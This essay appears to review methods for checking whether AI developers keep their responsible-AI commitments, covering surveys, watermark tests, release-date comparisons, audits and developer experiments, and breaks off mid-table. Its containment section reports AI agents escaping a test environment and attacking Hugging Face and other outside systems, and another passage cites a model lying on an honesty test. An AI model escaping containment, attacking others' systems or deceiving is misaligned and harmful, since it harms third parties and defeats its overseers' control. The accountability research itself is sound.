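Surveys can reach more organizations than interviews, and some compare what executives believe about their company with the practices they report. The 2024 edition of Australia's Responsible AI Index, commissioned by the government's National AI Centre, found that 78% of businesses believed they were implementing AI safely and responsibly, but that by the index's measure this was correct in only 29% of cases. The centre promotes responsible AI to businesses, so it has some interest in showing that they need help.

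The gap is informative because executives in a single survey gave a favorable general answer and then reported too few specific practices to support it. But the specific answers are also self-reports. An executive who says the company reviews its models for bias may be thinking of a policy that nobody follows, so even the lower figure could be too high. It could also be too low for some practices, if executives don't know about work their engineers do.

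Executives may know their companies' policies better than they know how developers work. Deng and colleagues describe a 2024 survey by Bughin of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, who broadly agreed that their companies had responsible AI policies. The survey also found that organizations struggled to apply guidelines from major technology companies, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development. The engineers working at those stages would be better placed than executives to explain what they did instead.

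Survey percentages can also rest on few people. Holstein and colleagues reported that 23% of respondents said it was at least "very" accurate to say that their team had fairness metrics. Because earlier answers determined who saw each question, only 26% of the 267 respondents, or about 69 people, were asked this one. About 16 of them agreed. The figure describes those 69 people adequately, but it is a poor estimate for the industry.

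### Who takes part and what they leave out

Most of these studies recruited people through personal contacts, social media and referrals from earlier participants, which tends to attract people who care about the subject. Holstein and colleagues also approached teams whose products had received bad publicity, and acknowledged that their interviewees may have been unusually motivated. This can bias the results in either direction. Enthusiasts probably use guidance more than their colleagues do, which makes uptake look too high, but they also run into more resistance and may have more to say about it.

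To reach people who would never volunteer for an interview, a researcher could sample releases instead. They could list a company's last 20 releases, choose six at random and ask to speak to the people who worked on them, whether or not those people care about responsible AI. This requires the company's help, and the company may try to steer the researcher toward its best teams. Researchers can also reach non-volunteers by observing them at work. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* draws on observations of three governance meetings, eight project meetings and four working sessions between a data scientist and a member of the governance team.

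Confidentiality keeps many practitioners from taking part in interviews. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* reports 25 interviews from more than 150 people contacted. Many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Holstein and colleagues met similar fears about trade secrets and press coverage, so they promised to destroy recordings after transcription, remove identifying details and let interviewees review their quotations. Such promises encourage people to speak, but participants may soften the quotations they review. Former employees can sometimes speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date and some left on bad terms.

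When interviews are anonymized, readers can't compare them with the company's published documents. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), an interview study in a small, specialized field, describes employers, job titles, technologies and locations only in general terms so that nobody can identify the participants. Researchers can make the comparison themselves before removing the names, and could then report, for example, that the interviews contradicted the model card for four of 12 releases.

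People who do take part may give answers that make them or their employer look good, a tendency called social desirability bias. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* describes a director at a large technology company who said he had never noticed an ethics or fairness problem around a launch, because the company was "well-managed". Academics had publicly criticized his company, including his part of it, several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been protecting the company, or he may not have known. Ethics staff who want a larger budget also have reason to emphasize how little support they get.

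Anonymous surveys reduce this bias, and a method called randomized response can reduce it further. Suppose a survey asks engineers whether their team wrote its last model card after deciding to release the model. Each engineer privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then reveals nothing about any one person. If *y* is the share of people who say yes and *π* is the true share, then

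*y* = ½ + ½*π*, so *π* = 2*y* − 1.

If 65% of 200 engineers say yes, an estimated 30% of them wrote the card late. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 43%, twice as wide as it would be if all 200 had truthfully answered a direct question. The method fails if people don't trust it and say "no" regardless of the coin.

Even candid people can misremember. Someone who has worked on five releases may combine them into one tidy account, or remember the official procedure instead of what happened. It helps to interview people within a few weeks of a release and to ask them to check their calendar and project records as they answer. Recordings help preserve what they said, but Rakova and colleagues could record only 11 of their 26 interviews and relied on notes for the rest.

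### Asking about the last release

Asking practitioners about a particular release is more useful than asking whether they follow the framework, because anyone who has read the framework and agrees with it can easily say yes. Questions about a release are harder to answer with a general statement of good intentions, and they produce details, such as names and dates, that a researcher can check.

| General question | Question about the last release | What to ask to see |
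|---|---|---|
| Do you follow the framework? | Which risks did you test for, and who chose them? | The dated test plan |
| Do you write model cards? | Who wrote each section, and when? | The card's revision history |
| Does documentation affect decisions? | What did you change after starting the card? | The task or code change |
| Can safety staff stop a release? | Did anyone ask for a delay, and what happened? | Meeting notes or messages |
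| Is the template useful? | Which questions did you skip, and why? | The team's edited template |

Holstein and colleagues used this approach in their main interviews. They asked people to recall times when their team had discovered a fairness problem and to explain how the team decided what to do. The wording of the questions affected the answers. In the first interviews, some product managers reported no fairness problems until the interviewer asked about other surprising or unexpected issues, and then realized they had relevant experiences. Some ethics staff also avoid words such as "fairness" with product teams and offer to help make a better product instead, so an engineer may have followed their advice without thinking of it as ethics.

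Interviewers also need to avoid questions that assume the answer. Chang and Custis asked, "What motivated you to adopt documentation?" This was reasonable because they had chosen people who worked on documentation, but in a study of uptake it would presuppose adoption. "Would you have run this test without the guidance?" has a different weakness, because people can only guess what they would have done. It is better to ask who first proposed the test, what reasons that person gave and whether the team ran it for the previous release. The case for an effect is much stronger if the engineer who proposed the test cited the guidance and the team had never run it before.

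Questions to practitioners have to refer to particular advice. Many studies ask them about fairness or documentation in general, which makes it hard to connect the answers to anything a government or standards body published. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares commercial practice with the reasons 56 guidance documents give for involving the people an AI system affects. An evaluator of one framework could similarly choose five of its recommendations and ask practitioners what happened to each during their last release.

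No single person is likely to know everything the team did. The engineer who ran the tests may not know whether the results reached the person who approved the release, and that person may not know which tests the team dropped to save time. Holstein and colleagues tried to interview people in different roles on the same team, but managed it for only five of their 25 teams. Separate interviews matter because a junior engineer may not contradict a manager in the room. If the manager says the safety review took place before launch and the engineer remembers it happening afterward, the interviewer should ask both for the date on the review.

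## Checking what developers say against what they did

Researchers outside a company rarely see internal records such as a dated safety review, but they can test released products, compare public dates and read reports of incidents. A conduct indicator is a measure that researchers score from this kind of evidence instead of the developer's own description.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
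|---|---|---|
| Tests of released products | What the product does | Doesn't show why |
| Dated releases and repository records | The order of public events | Work and publication can happen at different times |
| Outside evaluators' accounts | Who had access, when and to what | The developer often controls access and publication |
| Incident reports | That a safeguard failed | Many incidents go unnoticed or undisclosed |
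| Whistleblower testimony | What happened inside the company | Often one person's view, and hard to check |
| Audits of internal records | Whether a promised step took place | The developer may choose what the auditor sees |

### Testing whether image generators mark their images

Companies could meet the White House commitment on AI-generated images and audio by using watermarks or provenance data, which is attached to a file and records its origin. This promise is one of the easiest to check, because anyone can generate an image and examine the file.

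Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, checked 50 widely used image generators for watermarking. They chose ten products from companies that use their own models, 30 other apps and websites from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and ten popular systems on Hugging Face. They saved at least two images from each system, using a neutral prompt ("A PhD student") and a prompt for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, or of a flood in Maastricht if the system refused. They inspected each file's metadata, the text stored alongside the picture. They also searched the systems' documentation and code for mentions of watermarks, and ran the detectors for those watermarks on the images from all 50 systems.

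The table is recounted from their results for individual systems.

| Kind of system | Systems | Hidden mark in at least some images | Hidden mark in all images | Automatic visible label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own model | 10 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Another company's model, used over a network connection | 15 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Undisclosed model under the provider's own brand | 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
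| All | 50 | 19 (38%) | 14 (28%) | 4 (8%) |

Providers may not have chosen to add some of these marks. Six systems had watermarks that their providers did not mention. The researchers detected them with a free software library that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use in their models, so some app makers may have got the watermark along with the model.

The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) names the first 15 signatories. Five of them had a product of their own in the sample (Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI), and all five marked their images. This fits the high watermarking scores that Wang and colleagues gave on the basis of documents, but it does not show that the promise caused the marking. Among the ten companies using their own models, all four signatories marked their images, but so did four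 of the six others: Ideogram, Midjourney, Runway and xAI. If signing made no difference, all four signatories would still be among the eight companies that marked their images one time in three:

(8 × 7 × 6 × 5) / (10 × 9 × 8 × 7) = 1/3.

Companies had other reasons to mark images. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies want to keep AI images out of their training data and off their social media platforms. The European Union also adopted a law in 2024 that would require marking from August 2026.

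It is less clear that the marks were robust. Twelve of the 19 systems used metadata, which anyone can remove and which social media platforms often strip from uploads. Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI used C2PA, an industry standard that adds a cryptographic signature so that others can verify the metadata. In May 2026, OpenAI added Google's SynthID, a watermark in the image itself, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. Marks can also be missing when a model runs outside its developer's product. Stability AI's website watermarked its images, but the researchers found no marks in images from two of the company's models on Hugging Face.

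Finding no mark in an image is weaker evidence than finding one. Researchers can detect many watermarks only with a tool from the company, and Meta had not shared one for the watermark it said it used. Some systems had no download button, and saving an image another way may have removed its metadata. The sample was also small, at two images per system, and a system that marked half of its images at random would produce two unmarked ones a quarter of the time.

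Even a working mark helps the public only if someone shows it to them. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. It found that the platforms correctly labeled only 169 (33%), and that Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools. The companies that responded did not dispute the findings.

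Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, much as researchers retested the face-analysis products criticized in the Gender Shades study. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67% of the content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that did not improve. One cause, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, is that Meta's image generator records an image's AI origin in a type of metadata that Instagram reads but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube do not. This is close to means–ends decoupling, since Meta marks the images but most people who see them elsewhere never learn that AI made them.

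The White House signatories also promised tools for checking whether content came from their systems. In August 2026, when laws in California and the European Union began to require such tools, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for them at 13 providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven seemed to have no public detector. Among the rest, only one detector recognized every image from its own company's generator. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that the EU law requires neither independent audits of the marks nor a shared way of testing them, so outsiders still depend on the companies' own detectors.

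### Comparing release dates with safety reports

A timing test compares the day the public first got access to a model with the day its developer published a safety report. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published a model card 22 days later, on April 16. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) describes the card as a simplified six-page document. Google published a longer report in late June. The campaign group PauseAI records that the card did not mention outside testing until April 28, when Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them.

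In April, Google told *Fortune* (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that its testers included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. But it told *Time* that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March 25 release. The dates show that Google published its report late and that the institute could not have influenced the initial release, but not whether Google finished its own tests in time.

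Several later releases raised similar questions.

| Release | Date | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | "Not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by July 17 | No reply to reporters |
| Google's update to Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 12, 2026 | No new report | It ran on Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had already evaluated |
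| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | Only for GPT-5.4 Thinking | For an earlier Pro version: same underlying model |

OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 fits the July 2023 White House text, which covers only models more powerful than the industry's frontier. xAI had not signed that text, but it had promised in Seoul to be transparent about its risk assessments (Fortune, 2025).

The Deep Think case is harder to judge. In its framework, Google promises an evaluation when an update materially increases performance. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A week later, Google introduced Gemini 3.1 Pro (SiliconANGLE, *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks*, 2026). Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, infers that Deep Think had already been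 running on the new model. This evidence is circumstantial, since Deep Think also uses more computation on each answer, which can raise scores without a new model. Google later said that it had run additional safety evaluations before launch, but outsiders could not check them.

The complaint about GPT-5.4 Pro shows why researchers should check whether a product is a separate model before they score it. The LessWrong post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* at first treated Pro as a separate, untested model. It was corrected after readers pointed out that Pro versions probably use the same model with more computation. In its report on GPT-5, OpenAI had said that tests of the ordinary version were good proxies for the Pro version. It still ran the biological tests on GPT-5 Pro, because the extra computation could improve the results and the model was close to a risk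 threshold. The post did not establish whether OpenAI had done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro.

These cases can't show how often reports are late, because people noticed them only when something seemed wrong. Some models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking, did come with a report. To estimate a rate, a researcher would list every major release by each company over a fixed period and record the release and report dates from archived pages. They would also have to decide in advance whether "experimental" and "preview" versions count as releases. The British lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, which is the easiest rule to apply.

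Release records can also show whether a developer kept a numerical promise. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. The company's published figures are enough to show that the release conflicted with the threshold, but not whether the exception was reasonable.

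### Keeping only the letter of a promise

A company can keep a promise as written and still leave out what most readers would expect. The White House commitment on bug bounties gives "unsafe behaviors" as an example of a weakness to report, but it also lets companies add their AI systems to an existing program. That program may pay only for ordinary software flaws and exclude jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

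Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, found that Google, Microsoft and Meta had bounty programs that technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks. OpenAI's bounty program excluded all problems with its models. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies, criticized OpenAI for this but told Transformer that the commitment's wording was vague enough that such a program arguably complied. A conduct indicator could instead record whether someone who reports a jailbreak is eligible for payment, and how many such reports the company has paid for.

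The White House text on red-teaming is similarly open to interpretation. Under it, companies should pay significant attention to whether models can copy themselves, but Meta told Transformer that it did not test for this specifically. Meta tested for autonomous hacking, which it might consider a related ability. The text also sets no minimum time for testing.

In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o through in one week. A whistleblower quoted in the article said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch, and added, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI told the *Post* that it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

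This is fairly good evidence that the testing was rushed, because it is specific and comes from an insider, and OpenAI did not contradict the one-week figure in its answer. It is much weaker evidence that the testing was inadequate. A large team can do a lot in a week, and no public log shows which tests OpenAI planned, ran or dropped. The report also doesn't show that GPT-4o was dangerous. But it does give information about the time spent on testing, which document scores miss. OpenAI was one of only two companies to pass Wang and colleagues' indicator on the range of risks tested, and a company would earn the same point on that indicator for a week of testing as for three months.

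### What incidents reveal about containment

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. Anthropic eventually disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's own assessment, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

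Scoring documents would not have revealed these problems. None of the eight White House commitments covers keeping a model away from other people's systems during testing, so Wang and colleagues had no indicator for it. The closest commitment concerns the theft or leaking of model weights. An indicator for containment policies would not have revealed the problems either, because a company can have a sound written policy and still connect a test to the internet by mistake.

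California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from November 2026, alleges that OpenAI's conduct directly conflicted with its public assurances. According to the state, the company had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it. No court has tested the state's allegations yet, but OpenAI's account is already evidence about its monitoring.

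Incident reports establish that a safeguard failed at least once, but the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. Let *N* be the number of incidents at a company, *d* the share it detects and *p* the share of detected incidents it discloses. If nobody else reports them, the public will learn of

*R* = *N* × *d* × *p*

incidents. A company that has four incidents and detects and discloses them all will report four. One that has 20, detects a fifth of them and discloses half of those will report two, and will look safer. Researchers can partly correct for this by looking for reports from victims, and by asking how each incident came to light. A company that finds its own failures quickly has better monitoring than one that hears about them from others.

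Incidents can also change what developers do. Constantin reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules because of the breakout. A researcher who compared OpenAI's testing before and after new voluntary guidance in 2026 could easily mistake the effect of the incident for the effect of the guidance.

### When the law makes a framework binding

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the framework must cover how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. Companies may redact parts of the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Companies largely set their own rules, but the California Legislature's analysis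 of the bill lists failing to follow their own framework as grounds for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving officials the means to check the companies' claims. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and submit confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risks from internal use. From 2027, the state will publish an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents.

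Officials can therefore compare a published framework with public safety reports and these confidential filings, but developers write the filings. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that SB 53 does not directly require outside evaluation, and that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check. It says the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record could later show that a company's claims were false. Employees could supply some of that evidence, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed which employees the law protects.

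State officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Meanwhile, the state used its older powers to investigate. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), a statement from the California Attorney General's Office, announced a subpoena to OpenAI in September. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over internal records that no outside researcher could obtain. The title page of the November complaint cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

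The clearest public dispute about compliance with SB 53 concerns a framework that OpenAI published in May 2026. Under it, the company assigns each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of publishing no tiers for three releases between June and September: the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It published evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says these do not assess loss of control.

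Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing from the published reports. To find out whether OpenAI assigned them internally, officials could ask for the dated assessments. California does not appear to have ruled on the accusation by early December.

A law that binds companies to their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Gallagher, who writes about the Midas Project's work, reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. It is much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic could follow it fully without keeping any of the more demanding promises in its voluntary policy, so a study that measured only legal compliance would not show whether the company kept those promises.

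### What an audit can and cannot check

Auditors with access to internal records can check promises that leave no public trace. If a developer promised to test models before release, auditors could compare the dates on the test plan, the test logs, the approval and the release. They could also check that the model in the logs is the version customers received, and that the person who approved the release had seen the results. Automatic logs are better evidence than a summary written for the auditor, because they are harder to alter afterward.

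How much an auditor can check depends on their access. An auditor who sees only a system card can find gaps and overstatements in it, as outside researchers did in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, but can't tell whether the company dropped an unfavorable test. An auditor who can use the model but not see the logs can repeat some tests but can't tell when the company first ran them.

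Researchers should also state who selected the auditor, who paid, and who could change or block the audit report, since these affect the auditor's independence. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a more lenient one next time. This problem will also arise for the six companies that agreed in 2026 to hire outside auditors under a White House accord. If an auditor needs the company's permission to publish, the public may never hear about a serious failure the auditor finds.

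Even independent auditors with full access need a meaningful standard to check against. Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its Frontier Compliance Framework because the framework requires so little. Financial auditing avoids this problem because a separate body, overseen by a government regulator, writes the accounting rules. Vague rules also make audits harder. In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, which Gallagher says should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behavior. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. An auditor would have had to decide what the rule meant before checking whether OpenAI had followed it.

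The choice of what to examine can determine the result. Suppose that a company made 20 releases and skipped a promised test for four of them. If the company picks five releases for the audit, it can easily leave out all four. If the auditor picks five at random, the chance of including at least one of the four is

1 − (16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 72%.

With ten releases, the chance rises to about 96%. The auditor needs a complete list of releases to choose from, including models the company used only internally, and should choose after the company has finished its records for all of them.

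## Running experiments with developers

An audit can show that a team tested a model before release, but not that the team would have skipped the test without the guidance. An experiment can show whether guidance changes what teams do, because the researcher decides who gets it. If the researcher tosses a coin to decide which teams receive a template, careful and careless teams are equally likely to get it. A later difference between the groups then comes from either the template or luck, and the researcher can use statistics to estimate how large a difference luck would produce.

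Nobody can observe both *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ for the same developer. But a randomly chosen group with the guidance shows roughly what the average *Y*₁ would be for everyone, and the other group shows the average *Y*₀. Therefore

average effect ≈ average outcome with guidance − average outcome without it.

An experiment does not show the effect on each developer. If it were run on many developers like the four invented ones in the first section, it would find the average effect of +1, but it would not show that one kind of developer had improved a lot and another had become slightly worse.

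The researcher has to choose what to randomize, such as people, teams, repositories or manuscripts. Randomizing individual engineers gives the largest groups, but an engineer who gets a checklist may share it with a colleague who was not supposed to have it. Randomizing whole teams mostly prevents this, at the cost of precision, because people on the same team tend to work alike. If each team has *m* members and the correlation between their outcomes is *ρ*, the effective sample size is the number of people divided by

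1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With 20 teams of eight and a correlation of 0.2 between teammates' outcomes, the sample size is effectively divided by 2.4, so 160 engineers provide about as much information as 67 independent ones.

The treatment also has to be specific. Emailing engineers a framework and requiring them to complete a form before launch are different treatments and could have very different effects. The researcher can measure any level of uptake, but an experiment that measures only documentation can't show whether testing changed, however well it was randomized.

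Few researchers have run such experiments. Of the 37 publications on responsible AI tools that Berman and colleagues reviewed, only four directly discussed whether a tool was effective. The most common evaluation methods were workshops, worked examples and follow-up surveys, and in three publications the tool's developers described their own experience using it. Many evaluations judged a tool by how well it fitted practitioners' existing work, although most such tools are meant to change that work.

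### Eleven hypothetical decisions

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. The participants, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the ACM code was central to the company's culture. They read a short version and could open the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

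Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations, choosing between two actions or answering "unsure". Seven came from questions on an online forum for programmers and four from an earlier study of business students. None of the answers differed significantly between people who had seen the code and people who had not, among either students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Of the 78 people who had seen the code, 26 (33%) said they would write software to evade a test, compared with 28 of the 90 who had not (31%).

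A result like this shows only that the researchers did not detect an effect, so its value depends on how large an effect they could have detected. Statistical power is the probability that a study will get a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the smallest difference they can detect with that power is about

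*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂).

Here *d* is the standardized difference, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Comparison | With code | Without code | Smallest detectable *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 people split equally | 84 | 84 | 0.43 |
| All participants, actual groups | 78 | 90 | 0.43 |
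| Professionals only | 49 | 56 | 0.55 |
| Students only | 29 | 34 | 0.71 |

The slightly unequal groups make almost no difference. McNamara and colleagues analyzed students and professionals separately, however, so the last two rows describe their actual tests. They also corrected for testing 11 situations, which makes each effect harder to detect. If the code had changed the professionals' answers in only one situation, the smallest detectable difference would have been about 0.72.

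Even an effect of 0.43 is large. On a question that divides the control group evenly, it means moving from 50% to about 71%. A code that moved the figure from 50% to 60% would be worth having, but a study with two groups of 84 would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Detecting a standardized difference of 0.2 with 80% power requires about 390 people in each group. The result for the test-evading software is similarly imprecise, with a confidence interval running from a 12-point fall in willingness to write it to a 16-point rise.

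Some features of the design also made an effect harder to find. Both groups heard that their employer valued ethics, so the experiment tested only what the code added to that statement. A few situations left little room for improvement. For example, only 12 of the 168 participants said they would copy company data to a personal drive to work at home. Combining the 11 answers into one score would have reduced the noise, but the researchers would first have had to decide which option was better in each situation.

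McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect. Their own experiment is reasonable evidence that reading a code once does not greatly change developers' decisions. It can't rule out a modest effect, and it did not test the effect of an employer training people on a code or enforcing it.

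Another result suggests that examples may work better than principles. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But the study did not randomize who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

It is easier to test whether a document helps engineers notice a problem than whether it changes what they build. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, distinguished three activities: recognizing an ethical issue, working out its details, and deciding what to do and doing it. She gave 23 machine learning engineers and students a request from a fictional chain of jewelry stores that wanted to recognize repeat thieves and detect "suspicious behavior" on camera, along with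 171 photos of faces as possible training data. About 89% of the people in the photos appeared to be white and 71% appeared to be men. Boyd randomly chose 11 participants to also receive a datasheet. All 23 participants worked on their own computers for about 25 minutes, saying their thoughts aloud.

Ten of the 11 participants with a datasheet opened it. Seven of the 11 mentioned an ethical issue while working on the task, compared with four of the 12 without a datasheet. This is encouraging, but if the datasheet had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favor about 15% of the time. The totals rose to eight with a datasheet and seven without when Boyd interviewed participants about their plans, before she asked about ethics. Boyd coded the recordings herself and could see whether a datasheet was on the screen.

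By the end of the interview, after the interviewer had asked directly about ethical or legal issues, all 12 people without a datasheet had named at least one. The only participant who never did had a datasheet but didn't open it. Asking a simple question may therefore have much of the same effect as providing a long document, at least when the dataset has obvious problems. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were thinking about bias in policing.

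The experiment provides much less evidence about how developers act. Participants made too few unprompted decisions for Boyd to compare the groups. The four who considered replacing the dataset all had a datasheet, but none had to find another dataset or explain the delay to a client. Participants who noticed a problem also did not always come up with a good solution. Two considered darkening the skin of white people in the photos. One realized this was probably a bad idea, while the other started looking for a way to automate it.

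Boyd wrote the datasheet herself and included a warning that the photos were mostly of white men. Her experiment therefore tested whether a candid datasheet helps its readers. Many advocates of documentation hope that having to write a datasheet makes a dataset's creators more careful, but the experiment did not test that effect.

Bhat and colleagues ran an experiment with DocML, their tool for writing model cards. DocML shows the recommended sections next to a data scientist's code, explains what belongs in each and points out empty ones when the user exports the card. The researchers randomly divided 16 people into two groups of eight and gave everyone a poor model card to improve. Participants had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and document one of them, then another 20 to build a new model and update the card.

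Three of the eight people with DocML added information about ethics, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity, and none of the eight without it did. If the tool made no difference, all three would still be in the DocML group one time in ten by chance. DocML users were no better at correcting the card. The researchers had planted three errors in each copy, and the DocML group fixed nine of 24 while the control group fixed ten. The tool did help people keep the card consistent with the notes in their code. Six of the eight DocML users did this in the first task, compared with two of the eight in the control group.

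Writing that a model uses race improves its documentation. To find a change in practice, Bhat and colleagues would have had to check whether people who wrote this also tested the model on different racial groups or built it differently. They would have preferred to watch developers use DocML over a long period, but considered this infeasible because so few people write model cards. They also acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to test reminders, since they had just told both groups about model cards.

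In 2025, *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* compared vivid stories about how a participant's own system might cause harm with more ordinary ones. It tested them on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular interest in responsible AI. In one vivid story, software that schedules elevator repairs neglects an elevator that only one disabled employee uses. People who read the vivid stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms and added five times as many new categories of harm. Recruiting people without a prior interest is a strength, but the outcomes were still time, attention and lists of harms. The researchers also note that methods such as games and reminders can lose their effect as the novelty wears off.

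In *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), about 400 AI engineers each developed an algorithm to predict people's performance in math. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives, awareness of ethical issues and technical knowledge, then measured bias in 8.2 million predictions. Because this measured what the engineers built, an engineer who noticed the risk of bias but did nothing about it would score no better than one who never noticed.

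Biased training data caused most of the biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives when they had better data. Helping a team get better data through guidance may therefore achieve more than only asking the team to think about bias. The same design would work for testing a published framework. Engineers could build a system with or without the framework, and researchers could test the systems without knowing who had used it.

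### A mandatory checklist at a scientific journal

The closest large field test of a documentation template comes from animal research. The ARRIVE guidelines, published in 2010, list what scientists should report about animal experiments, such as how they chose the number of animals. Many journals endorse the guidelines, but reporting has improved little. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (2019), Hair, Macleod and colleagues tested whether a stronger request to follow the guidelines would improve reporting at *PLOS ONE*, a large online journal.

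Between March and June 2015, researchers randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to a journal to either its usual process or a request for a completed ARRIVE checklist. Authors in the checklist group were told by email that their manuscript could not proceed without the checklist, which had to give the page where each item appeared. If authors ignored the request twice, the journal let the manuscript continue. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

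Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the experiment, so they had no reason to behave unusually. The researchers removed the checklists from the accepted manuscripts, and two people independently scored each manuscript without knowing which group it belonged to. The main outcome was compliance with all 38 parts of the guidelines, which none of the 672 accepted manuscripts achieved.

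| What the manuscript reported | Usual process | Checklist request |
|---|---|---|
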